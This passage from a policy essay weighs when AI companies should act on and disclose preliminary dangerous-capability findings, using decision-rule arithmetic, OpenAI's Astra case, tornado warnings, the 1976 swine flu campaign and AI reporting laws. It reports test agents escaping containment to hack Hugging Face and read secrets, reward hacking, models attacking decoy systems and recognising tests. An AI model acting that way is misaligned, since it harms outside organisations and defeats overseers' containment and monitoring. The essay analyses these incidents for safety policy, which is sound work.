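Mythos also shows how much public alarms depend on the company. The institute later documented 19 unauthorised actions by AI models during hacking tests, most of them by Mythos 5 and only two involving GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet OpenAI announced a pause in August, while Anthropic maintained that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The two companies were not judging identical evidence, and unauthorised actions reveal more about a model's behaviour than about the limits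 of its ability. Even so, the number of public alarms is a poor guide to which company has the more dangerous models.

### The six alarms compared

| Alarm | First signal | When, and to whom | Steps taken | Time to confirmation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, weapons | Clearly better test results than Sonnet 3.7 | May 2025, to the public at release | ASL-3 safeguards | None after nine months | Open |
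| ChatGPT agent, biology | OpenAI's models approached the High level | June 2025, to the public, a month before release | Stronger safeguards, more testing, outside experts | None after 14 months | Open |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Deep Think, hacking and weapons | Models reached alert thresholds | 2025, to the public | More frequent tests and faster work on protections after the hacking alert | Both models judged below the critical level | Open, because the alerts concern later models |
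| OpenAI's upcoming models, hacking | Scores rose from 27% to 76% in three months | December 2025, to the public | Planning as if each new model could be High | About two months | Upheld by OpenAI |
| Anthropic's models, AI research | Threshold became harder to rule out | February 2026, to the public | Regular risk reports, outside review | None after nine months | Open |
| Astra, hacking | A few days of tests, plus expert judgement | August 2026, to the government and the public | Tighter security, more monitoring, partial pause | 25 days | Upheld by OpenAI |

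Two of the six alarms were upheld, four are unresolved, and no company appears to have publicly withdrawn one. The closest case is Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic cleared before release after considering whether it needed ASL-3. Anthropic's 2024 decision to drop autonomous replication as a trigger for ASL-3 was not a withdrawal, because it changed a rule rather than a finding about a particular model.

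### Why there are no false alarms on the list

Companies have settled two of the six early alarms, and both were justified, but two cases are too few to show that early alarms are always right. If the four open alarms all turn out to be false, only a third of the six will have been justified. Even if only 22% of alarms were justified, there would be about a 5% chance of two in a row being justified (0.22² ≈ 0.05). That calculation treats the two settled alarms as independent, although both concern hacking and come from the same company.

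Companies also choose which alarms to publish. Suppose a company gets ten internal alarms in a year and dismisses six after a few days of extra tests. It announces the other four, later confirms two and leaves two open. The public would see two correct alarms and no false ones, although at least six of the ten were false.

Both upheld alarms are about hacking, probably because experts can check a break-in within days, while no trial has yet settled how much models help with biological weapons. The 25 days OpenAI needed for Astra are therefore a poor guide to how long a biology alarm might stay open.

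The table also cannot show how many dangerous models set off no alarm, because it contains only alarms that companies raised. The July prototype is therefore missing, whether or not it was over the threshold. In the terms OpenAI uses for its tests, the table provides a little evidence about precision and none about recall.

A company could make its record much easier to judge by publishing the number of internal alerts it dismisses each year and setting a date to review each precaution. OpenAI could state now which laboratory result would lead it to lower the biology rating and which would lead it to call the threshold confirmed.

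## What a premature alarm and a late alarm cost

Companies have settled too few alarms for the record to show whether they tend to act too early or too late. A company with a preliminary finding still has to decide, and it can at least compare what the two mistakes would cost. Suppose it can escalate now or test the model for another w days first. If it escalates now, it pays for restrictions at a cost of c per day, whether or not the model is dangerous. If the alarm turns out to be false, it also loses credibility worth F. But if the model is over the capability threshold, the restrictions prevent an expected harm of h per day. Where p is the probability that the model is over the threshold, the company should escalate now if

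p × h × w > c × w + (1 − p) × F

Deciding whether to escalate a finding before it is confirmed means weighing the expected harm that early action prevents against the losses the restrictions cause plus the expected loss of credibility.

Here p = 0.3, close to the 33% that one positive test gave in the earlier example, and w = 25, the number of days between OpenAI's Astra announcement and its confirmation. The other two values are invented. A day of restrictions causes a loss of 1 unit (c = 1), and a false alarm causes as much loss as ten such days (F = 10). The right side is then 25 + 0.7 × 10 = 32 and the left side is 7.5 × h, so early escalation is better if h is above about 4.3. In other words, the expected harm from leaving a dangerous model unrestricted for a day would have to be more than about 4.3 times the loss from a day of restrictions.

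If restrictions cost $1 million a day, the break-even harm is about $4.3 million a day. In the earlier example, a 1 in 1,000 monthly chance of a $200 billion disaster averages about $6.7 million of harm a day. That is above break-even, so on those figures the company should act now.

### How the answer moves

Dividing both sides by p × w gives a break-even harm of c/p + (1 − p) × F/(p × w). In the table, only one input changes at a time.

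| Change from the base case | Break-even h |
|---|---|
| None (p = 0.3, w = 25, c = 1, F = 10) | 4.3 |
| Danger less likely: p = 0.1 | 13.6 |
| Danger more likely: p = 0.6 | 1.9 |
| Short wait: w = 2 | 15.0 |
| Long wait: w = 100 | 3.6 |
| Light restrictions: c = 0.1 | 1.3 |
| Heavy restrictions: c = 3 | 10.9 |
| No loss of credibility: F = 0 | 3.3 |
| Large loss of credibility: F = 50 | 8.0 |

The longer the remaining tests will take (w), the stronger the case for acting before they finish, because a false alarm damages the company's credibility only once, while a dangerous model stays unprotected every day the company waits. When two more days of testing would settle the matter, it usually makes sense to wait before taking a step that would be embarrassing to reverse.

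A company should also run the calculation separately for each step it is considering, because the same finding can easily justify extra monitoring but not a publicly announced halt to training. Monitoring that nobody outside the company hears about might have c = 0.1 and F = 0, which lowers the break-even harm to 0.33. The halt might have c = 3 and F = 50, which raises it to 14.7.

### What the rule leaves out

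Nobody can measure h for a disaster that has never happened. If the monthly chance in the example were 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, h would fall to about $0.67 million a day and the company should wait. A company can partly get around the lack of a measurement by calculating the break-even chance. With restrictions at $1 million a day and $200 billion at stake, the base case breaks even when a dangerous model carries about a 1 in 1,600 chance of disaster per month. Executives who can't estimate the chance may still be able to say whether they think it is higher.

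Putting a dollar value on h is itself a problem, since the worst outcomes include thousands of deaths. Someone who refuses to price them can still use the rule to compare two protective steps, but not to decide how much protection is enough.

The rule also assumes that competitors don't react. If a pause leads a less careful rival to speed up, as in the collective-action argument, the pause prevents less harm overall and h should be smaller. The restrictions may also work only partly. If they stop only half of the harm, an unrestricted model would have to be twice as dangerous, at about 8.5 units a day, for acting early to be worthwhile.

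The rule understates the case for acting early because it counts all w days of restrictions as a loss even when the alarm is justified. Some of the money spent in that time goes on safeguards the company would have had to build anyway. If all of it did, the restrictions would be a loss only when the alarm was false, and the break-even harm would fall from 4.3 to about 3.3. Experiments that staff couldn't run in those weeks are a loss either way, so the true figure is between the two.

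After h, F is the hardest input to estimate, because it has to include how a false alarm affects everyone's future behaviour. Officials may ignore the next warning, or testers may hesitate to report the next strange score. A false alarm may also help, because staff have practised the response and will do it faster next time.

### What acting early cost OpenAI

OpenAI's slowdown in 2026 is the best available evidence on c, although much of it was unrelated to the preliminary finding about Astra. OpenAI was already tightening its infrastructure "at the cost of research velocity" when it first disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on July 21. By August 18, it reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". It has not given a dollar figure for either.

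The table separates the costs by what prompted them, as far as OpenAI's own accounts allow.

| Cost | What prompted it |
|---|---|
| Halt to research-cluster runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access | The break-in |
| Two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models meant for release | The break-in |
| Hold on the largest reinforcement learning run until August 28 | Unclear, probably both |
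| Monitoring of training and tests with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | A general tightening after both |
| Monitoring of all other tool use by Astra | The Astra finding |
| Pause on Astra work that did not meet the new security requirements | The Astra finding |
| Later release of Astra | Both |

The two-week pause is the easiest to misattribute, because OpenAI described it in the same August post as the Astra restrictions and it included some of Astra's training. OpenAI later clarified that the pause followed the Hugging Face incident. Attributing it to the Astra alarm would therefore overstate the disruption caused by early escalation. The pause and the restrictions aren't entirely separate, though. According to Axios, OpenAI told reporters that the August measures were part of a broader tightening as models became more capable, not simply a reaction to the break-in.

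OpenAI has quantified only the cost of monitoring, which it puts at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored. Inference is the computation used to run a model rather than train it. A company that spends a hypothetical $10 million a month running models under this monitoring would spend about another $2 million monitoring them. The percentage applies only to the monitored work, so monitoring would take much less than a fifth of the company's total computing. OpenAI adds that the cost varies substantially between workloads, and a spokesperson said the figure reflects internal research, according to The Next Web.

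The Astra alarm extended the monitoring only to Astra's remaining uses of tools, so most of even this figure comes from other monitoring. A company that already monitors this widely would need little extra monitoring to respond to its next preliminary finding.

Pausing work can also delay safety research. The restrictions on Astra held up some safety and alignment work, though OpenAI gave priority to restarting it.

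### Users who get blocked

After release, customers bear part of the burden. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to disrupt users more at launch than it wanted in the long run. The safeguards can slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work, tasks that seem unrelated to hacking, and agents that simply run for a long time. In ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, users may be able to review a flagged action and continue, but for developers using OpenAI's API, the task stops.

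Even a low error rate can affect many people. Hypothetically, if customers ran 5 million harmless tasks a day and the monitor wrongly stopped 1 in 1,000, it would interrupt 5,000 tasks a day. In exchange, when OpenAI tested Astra with requests meant to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, it refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

These limits show what users lose when a company releases a model under precautionary safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary. They are not strictly a consequence of acting early, because they took effect after OpenAI had confirmed the finding.

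Defenders' losses matter most here, because they can't use the model's best features to find their own weaknesses while those features are withheld. In Muncaster (2026), *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns*, Nick Mo of Ridge Security Technology argues that limiting legitimate customers makes security harder, since attackers already use freely downloadable models with their refusals removed. If those models were as good as Astra, h would be close to zero, because restricting Astra would prevent almost nothing. Mo says they have similar capabilities but gives no test results, and Astra clearly outperformed OpenAI's previous model. His objection is stronger for abilities that many models share than for the ones that made Astra worth an alarm.

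### When precautions came too late

The Hugging Face break-in shows how a late response can do more harm than an early one. Around the end of May, an OpenAI team noticed agents going online without permission and using an improvised message board. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents using the board to move through the network. According to Axios, the people on call decided the test did not need to stop. The attack on Hugging Face came to light in July.

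Stopping one test in June would have disrupted OpenAI's work very little. By late August, the agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's systems. OpenAI had stopped a large part of its research and then paused training for two weeks, and Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to a faster response. Responding sooner looks easier now than it was then, since outsiders don't know how many similar alerts turned out to mean nothing.

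This was mainly a failure of containment and conduct, and only arguably a missed capability threshold. OpenAI was running the test to measure hacking ability and had deliberately switched off the safeguards that protect its public products. It concluded from retrospective testing that those safeguards would have prevented the incident. The models were trying to get the test answers, and OpenAI also found that in some training runs it had rewarded models that reached their goals by exploiting their environment. An earlier, more accurate capability score would have helped only if it had led OpenAI to isolate the test better, as a Critical rating for the research prototype should have done.

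Models can also behave better even as they become more capable. OpenAI built a later test with decoy targets to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing a difficult hacking task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, attacked the decoys in 56% of tests, while Astra, which is better at hacking, never did. Astra may have recognised some of the tests, so it could behave worse in real use. Still, the expected harm depends on how a model behaves and how well the company contains it, as well as on what it can do, so a company that looks only at the capability threshold will misjudge h.

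Other cases in 2026 were similar. Muncaster reports that three of Anthropic's models reached the internet from a test environment and broke into outside organisations, and that the UK AI Security Institute saw OpenAI and Anthropic models target real people and organisations during its tests. Meta has also said its models hacked real systems during testing before release. These were also failures of containment or conduct. The testers were trying to find out how capable the models were, and their precautions were too weak for models as capable as these turned out to be.

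Testers often work with a model that refuses very little, so the model can be at its most dangerous while the company is still collecting its first evidence. This is a good reason to isolate tests on suspicion alone. Isolation takes fairly little effort and attracts no publicity, so c and F are both small. But none of these incidents caused harm anywhere near the scale that OpenAI's thresholds are meant to prevent, so we can infer very little from them about how large h would be in a catastrophe.

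### Tornado warnings that come to nothing

The fear about crying wolf is that people stop responding to warnings after earlier ones prove false. Weather forecasters have tested this far more often than AI companies could. About three-quarters of US tornado warnings are false alarms.

The best-known evidence that false alarms lead to more deaths comes from Simmons and Sutter (2009), *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*. They compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false-alarm ratios, meaning the share of warnings that no tornado followed. When the ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12–29% higher and expected injuries 14–32% higher, other things being equal. They also found that false alarms and warning times had effects of about the same size, so forecasters could not save lives just by issuing more warnings, with more false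 ones among them, or by issuing fewer.

Simmons and Sutter counted casualties, so they could only infer that people had ignored warnings. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) asked people within a month of each event what they had done. Fewer people had taken protective action in counties with higher false-alarm ratios, and the researchers estimated that a ratio ten percentage points higher went with about 18% lower odds of acting. Yet people had little idea how often their local warnings were wrong. Nearly two-thirds rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although the true ratio was above 50% in most areas, and the true ratio did not predict their ratings. People probably can't react to a rate they don't notice, so some other difference between the counties may be responsible. Trainor and colleagues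 urge significant caution about the result, and note that much of the earlier research on hurricanes and floods found no such effect.

*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) did not find that false alarms made people less likely to respond to tornado warnings. In four surveys of more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States, neither the actual false-alarm ratio nor the number of warnings predicted whether people took protective action. People who believed that false alarms were common were slightly more likely to act. When asked how they would respond after a false alarm, 58% said they would be more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, though 44% said they would be more critical of them.

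This study's reassuring result is less convincing because few participants lived in counties with reliable warnings, which left the researchers little to compare the others with. The average county false-alarm ratio was about 87%, and roughly 30% of participants lived where every warning had been false. The researchers also relied on what people remembered doing or expected to do.

According to Lim and colleagues' summary, *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) found that missed tornadoes, like false alarms, lowered trust in the National Weather Service and made people less willing to respond. The decision rule counts only the credibility lost through false alarms. If a company lost just as much credibility by failing to warn about a dangerous model, the break-even harm in the base case would fall from 4.3 to 3.9.

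Forecasters have since become more cautious about issuing warnings. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that their skill had not changed but they were using "a higher threshold for warning". They miss more tornadoes and give people less time to take cover. Simmons sees merit in the change because it reduces false alarms.

The percentages don't carry over to AI. The counties in Lim and colleagues' surveys averaged more than 12 tornado warnings in five years, and residents soon learned whether a tornado had come. AI companies have raised far fewer alarms, and most of those haven't been confirmed or refuted. A tornado warning also calls for a household to shelter briefly, while an AI alarm may call for a government to regulate an industry. The weather service has nothing to sell, but people can suspect an AI company of using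 an alarm as advertising, which could make F larger for AI than for tornadoes.

AI companies can still learn from tornado warnings that a warning service can be wrong most of the time without losing its audience. Participants in Lim and colleagues' study still thought that about 65% of tornado alerts were accurate. An AI company that raises one false alarm is nowhere near that level of error. If the company can't estimate F, it can work out how large F would have to be to change the decision. With h at 6.7 and the other inputs as in the base case, acting early is better unless a false alarm does as much harm as about 36 days of restrictions.

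Forecasters have also estimated the cost of responding to warnings. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that Americans spent 234 million hours a year under tornado warnings between 1996 and 2004, time worth $2.7 billion a year. Those warnings covered whole counties, and the paper examines the savings from drawing them around the storm instead. An AI company can similarly limit disruption by restricting only a model's hacking features.

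### The swine flu campaign of 1976

The US swine flu campaign is closer to an AI alarm in that experts had to act on a rare threat with very little evidence. In February 1976, laboratories identified a new flu virus, similar to the one behind the 1918 pandemic, among soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey. Tests indicated it had spread to more than 200 recruits. In March, President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country. About 45 million people received the vaccine, but no pandemic occurred.

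*Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) defends the choice to act early. David Sencer directed the Center for Disease Control (CDC), which recommended the campaign, and he lost his job over it. The CDC argued in its recommendation that the government "can tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness". In terms of the decision rule, it judged the harm from a premature alarm to be small and the harm from a late one to be very large. Sencer and Millar considered the campaign's $137 million budget minimal compared with the potential cost of a pandemic. They accept that the decision to begin vaccinating on the evidence from Fort Dix deserves serious debate.

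Only part of the plan had a real deadline. Manufacturers grew the vaccine in fertilised eggs and were about to slaughter the roosters they needed, which would have delayed production by several months. There was no such reason to hurry the injections, and one member of the government's advisory committee suggested making the vaccine and storing it. In *Swine flu of 1976* (Bulletin of the World Health Organization, 2009), Harvey Fineberg, who co-wrote a 1978 study of the campaign, says the fundamental flaw was that officials combined everything into one "go or no-go" decision.

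*Reflections*, a chapter of that study, proposes that officials could have prepared the vaccine but waited for a clear trigger, such as a second outbreak of a given size, before starting mass vaccination. Leading sceptics claimed that two months would have been enough to plan and vaccinate if the virus had reappeared. It is uncertain whether that would have been fast enough, since health officials feared that the disease would spread faster than they could respond.

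The chapter also criticises how officials described the risk. They told Ford that a pandemic was a strong possibility but refused to put a number on it. When months passed without another case, nobody could say how much the risk had fallen, so Ford had no grounds for changing course. A company that says only "we cannot rule it out" creates the same problem, because its executives have no value for p and won't know how much a reassuring test should change their minds.

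The campaign did hurt the CDC's credibility. Fineberg says this was partly because the agency had not set up a way to reconsider the plan, which became more controversial and damaging the longer it went on without any swine flu. If that is right, F grows while an organisation defends an alarm that the evidence no longer supports, and a company can limit F by withdrawing the alarm promptly.

Fineberg also compares the decision to buying home insurance. In most years the house doesn't burn down and the person who advised against insurance looks right, but the advice was still foolish. Similarly, if a company raises ten alarms that each have a 30% chance of being correct, about seven will be false, even if the company was right to raise every one.

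This example applies only loosely to AI. It is a single case, and neither account measures how many people ignored later health warnings because of it. The government also asked millions of healthy people to accept an injection, whereas an AI company mostly restricts itself. A false alarm that leads only to a few weeks of tighter security should therefore damage trust much less. The more useful lesson is to separate preparation from action, which applies directly to safeguards that a company can build now and switch on later.

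### Stopping on an unconfirmed side effect

The same campaign produced a second alarm, about the vaccine. Health agencies monitor new medicines for safety signals, which are illnesses that occur more often than chance would explain. In late 1976, doctors reported cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder, in people who had recently had the swine flu vaccine. Epidemiologists disagreed about whether cases had really increased, because the disorder also occurs without vaccination and officials were looking unusually hard for it. Officials suspended the campaign anyway on December 16.

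*Guillain-Barre syndrome following vaccination in the National Influenza Immunization Program* confirmed the signal. It counted 1,098 patients with the syndrome over four months, 532 of whom had recently had the vaccine. It estimated the added risk for adults at just under one case per 100,000 vaccinations. At that rate, vaccinating the remaining 155 million or so Americans could have caused roughly 1,500 more cases.

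It was easy to stop the vaccinations before the side effect was confirmed, because there was no swine flu to protect people from and stopping did almost no harm. Sencer and Millar point out that during a pandemic, the same signal would probably have justified continuing. The evidence about the side effect would have been the same, but c would have been measured in flu deaths. An AI company faces a similar difference when it decides whether to withhold a model that defenders urgently need or one that only writes better marketing copy.

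Waiting for a conventional trial would not have helped. In a trial of 30,000 people, a risk of 1 in 100,000 would produce an average of 0.3 extra cases. The Institute for Vaccine Safety's *Do Vaccines Cause Guillain-Barré Syndrome?* notes that clinical trials are far too small to study such a rare effect. Monitoring after release can detect it and can also show that a later product is safer. TIME's *Study Finds Small Risk Of Guillain-Barre Syndrome From H1N1 Vaccine* reports about 1.6 extra cases per million people vaccinated against the 2009 swine flu, roughly a sixth of the 1976 rate.

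AI companies can copy the willingness to act on a signal, but they lack much of what made the vaccine signal possible to check. Epidemiologists knew roughly how common the disorder was and could compare millions of vaccinated people with millions of unvaccinated ones. A company has only a few models and no comparison group, and it can't safely wait for cases to accumulate when one case might be a catastrophe. It could still measure a background rate of false alarms by running its tests on older models that years of use have shown to be harmless and counting how many set off the alarm.

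## When governments and the public should be told

The damage a false alarm does to a company's credibility depends on who hears it. If a company announces that its model may be dangerous and later corrects the statement, the correction can't undo what people have already done in response.

A company's safeguards cover only its own model, and a competitor may soon have one that is just as capable, as OpenAI did within about a month after Mythos was unveiled. Software maintainers, hospitals and health agencies therefore have reason to prepare even if the first company locks its model down perfectly, and notifying them can help them do so.

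Attackers may learn from a public notice what kind of attack is now feasible and which company's weights are worth stealing. The news can also move share prices, and anyone who hears it early could trade on it. A company can reduce these risks by leaving out details, but defenders can do little with a warning if they don't know what to defend.

The decision to notify governments or the public is separate from the decision to restrict the model. A company might tighten security the day after a first result and tell nobody for three weeks, or it might call a regulator at once and leave the model as it is.

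### What companies must report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents". Three of the four kinds involve actual harm. For example, the theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or injury. The fourth kind is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

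A worrying capability result is not an incident under this definition, even after the company confirms it. The state may still learn of it, because developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are due every three months unless the developer specifies another reasonable schedule. These developers must also publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. Astra went from a preliminary finding to release in 28 days, so a similar episode could begin and end between two quarterly summaries.

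The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines incidents in the same way. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the governor signed the final version in March, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers will then have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. The 72 hours start when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, which can be before it reaches a conclusion. Anthropic's 30-day publication period, by contrast, starts only when the company makes a determination.

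In the European Union, the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which companies can follow voluntarily to show that they comply, sets the deadlines. A company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, property or the environment. It has to report even if it only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model was the cause. But the requirement covers only incidents that have happened, so suspecting that a model has a dangerous capability does not trigger a report.

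Article 52 is the Act's nearest equivalent to a capability trigger. It requires a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks once a model meets the Act's test for systemic risk, or once the provider knows that it will. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations meets the test. Leading models are likely to exceed that threshold whether or not they show any alarming ability, so a notification is little evidence of a particular danger.

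| Rule | What triggers a report | Does a preliminary capability finding count? | Time allowed | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | A critical safety incident | No | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority in the 24-hour cases |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | A critical safety incident, or a reasonable belief that one has occurred | No | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, or a suitable authority in the 24-hour cases |
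| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | A serious incident, including one the model is reasonably suspected of causing | No, though it may change the company's forecasts | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |

The definitions matter as much as the deadlines. The Hugging Face break-in would probably count as a serious cybersecurity breach under the EU code, so a company would have five days to report it. In California, it would probably count only if the agents had deceived OpenAI as the fourth definition describes, because nobody has reported deaths, injuries or catastrophic losses. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that even the EU code doesn't settle the criteria for reporting serious incidents.

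New York could go further without a new statute. The RAISE Act allows the new office to consider additional reporting requirements that would promote safety and transparency, and these might include notice of capability findings. The extent of this power is uncertain, because a developer could object that the law's reporting duties concern incidents and periodic risk summaries.

### Forecasts in place of alarms

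The EU code requires each company to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its existing models has reached. The company divides a risk into tiers, defined mainly by what a model can do, and must include at least one tier that none of its models has reached. Its estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, but it has to explain its assumptions and uncertainties.

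*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) treats these estimates as a way for authorities to plan their response in advance. That is an advantage over incident reports, which arrive after something has gone wrong. But a company could satisfy the requirement with a range so wide that officials can't plan around it, and experienced forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress. The AI Office could make the estimates more useful by comparing each company's past forecasts with what happened.

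A preliminary finding can make a forecast out of date. Suppose a company tells the AI Office in January that it expects to reach the next tier between October and the following March, and a test in April suggests that its newest model may already be there. The code requires the company to keep the forecast up to date and to give the AI Office an unredacted copy of any update within five business days. But those five days start only once the company has approved the update internally, and the code sets no fixed number of days for that approval.

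The AI Office also receives a detailed report on each model, including test results, by the time the company puts it on the EU market. A company acting in good faith can send an interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later, so the office might not see the full results until three weeks after release.

The code's rules are stricter about what a company must do than about whom it must tell. If a company can reasonably foresee that a model's risk will soon be unacceptable, it must take measures to keep the risk acceptable before it proceeds. The EU can now check this more easily. In August 2026, it gained powers to inspect models due for release, restrict their access to the EU market and fine providers, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

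### The unpublished White House framework

Of these arrangements, only the US federal government's depends directly on a dangerous capability, but it is voluntary and covers only hacking. President Trump created it by executive order in June 2026. National security agencies measure models against classified benchmarks, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are "covered frontier models", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The government then asks the developer for access for up to 30 days before the model goes to selected "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order doesn't give the government authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

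The administration finished the detailed framework by its August 1 deadline. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reports that officials would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

Some secrecy is reasonable, because attackers could use a detailed hacking benchmark and developers could train their models to pass it. But the government could keep the test questions secret and still publish who should report, when and to whom. Without that information, a smaller developer with a preliminary finding may not know whether the government wants to hear about it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the preview largely left out open-source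 developers, and that a coalition from the left and right wants the framework published.

The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch its errors. The federation proposes that federally funded research centres assess the evaluation standards and that government agencies keep the final decision. It also wants published criteria for trusted partners, which would show defenders how to qualify for early access.

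The 30 days are also counted back from a model's release instead of starting at the first worrying result. In the hypothetical schedule at the start, benchmark scores pass the alert threshold on day 0 and the company plans to release the model on day 45. If trusted partners received it on the same day as everyone else, government access would begin on day 15 at the earliest. Officials would have a month to prepare for misuse after release, but this access would come too late to help with theft of the model or its escape from the laboratory in the first two weeks.

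### Borrowing from the reporting of software flaws

Security researchers who find a flaw in a program usually tell its maker privately, give the maker time to fix it, and then publish. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien et al., 2024) adapts this practice to AI capabilities that people can use for both good and harm. It proposes that developers, outside testers and others who find evidence of such capabilities send it to a central coordinator. The coordinator would pass the important reports to organizations that can investigate further and respond, such as government agencies and companies. Some reports could be mandatory and others voluntary.

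A developer that finds signs of a biological capability may not know which health officials to call, and those officials may not be able to tell a serious result from a faulty benchmark. A coordinator with technical staff could help by asking for the logs and checking whether another company has seen something similar. Two weak findings from different companies may justify a response even if neither would alone.

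The comparison with software flaws works best for hacking. If a model finds a particular flaw in a browser, the maintainers can reproduce the attack and repair the browser, and the danger shrinks as users update. Defenders have no such repair for a model's general ability to guide someone through making a pathogen. They can improve surveillance and stockpile treatments, but this may take years, so the usual practice of publishing after a few months could do more harm than good.

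A regulator could also require companies to notify it when a model reaches an alert threshold, before anyone knows whether the model has reached the capability threshold. Under Europe's incident rules, a company can file its first report with information missing, as long as it records the gaps, and must send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident. Reporting an incident under the code is not an admission of wrongdoing. Similar rules could apply to capability notices, which would include the test result, its margin of error, the company's estimate of the probability that the model is dangerous and the date of the next test.

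If companies also had to report when they dismissed a finding, a regulator could count the false alarms that the public never sees.

The main drawback is that a company can avoid sending notices by setting its alert threshold higher or by testing less often. The regulator would therefore need some influence over both. It would also need enough skilled staff to read the notices. If five companies each had ten alerts a year (invented figures), it would receive about one notice a week, and most might be false alarms.

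### A few officials or everyone

Confidential notice offers most of the benefits of early warning with fewer of the risks. Officials can receive details that would be dangerous to publish, and the company can withdraw a mistaken finding without retracting it publicly. California keeps incident reports, internal-use assessments and staff reports out of public records because, its legislature says, disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

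Under the decision rule from the discussion of costs, public notice can require a much larger benefit than notice to a regulator. This example keeps the base case's 30% chance of danger and 25-day wait, and assumes that giving notice takes almost no money or effort. If a false alarm to a regulator does as much harm as one day of restrictions, notice is worthwhile when it would prevent about 0.09 units of harm a day from a dangerous model (0.7 × 1 ÷ (0.3 × 25)). If a false public alarm does as much harm as 50 days of restrictions, public notice would have to prevent about 4.7 units a day, or 50 times as much, before counting any help it gives to attackers.

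In a survey reported in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), 70% to 91% of experts, depending on the type of risk, agreed that disclosing incidents, near misses and security threats to relevant parties would effectively reduce the risk. However, the question didn't cover capability findings, and "relevant parties" might not include the public.

Confidentiality also has drawbacks. A small group of officials can ignore a warning without anyone outside knowing they received it. Companies that receive early notice can protect themselves while their competitors and smaller organisations remain exposed. A public notice reaches defenders the company would not have thought to contact, and it makes dropping the matter quietly embarrassing for the company. OpenAI's announcement about Astra made that harder, because reporters and critics could then ask what had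 happened to the finding.

California's law slightly favours candour in public statements. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts those made in good faith that are reasonable in the circumstances. A company that accurately describes a finding as unconfirmed should therefore avoid liability even if the finding proves wrong. It takes a much greater legal risk if it publicly calls its model safe while withholding an alarming result.

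A company could give a regulator the details at once and publish a short summary by a fixed date, unless the regulator objects. When independent evaluators examine a model after its release, the EU code already bars the company from delaying their publications by more than 30 business days, except in exceptional cases such as when publishing would materially increase the risk. A similar limit for preliminary findings would give defenders a head start of about six weeks and still ensure that the public was eventually told.

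### When staff want to tell someone outside

A company may not report a result that a tester believes is serious, either because managers disagree or because they agree but want to keep it quiet. California's SB 53 protects employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the authority to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter.

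An employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Whether one positive test meets that standard is uncertain, especially if the model is still more likely to be safe than dangerous.

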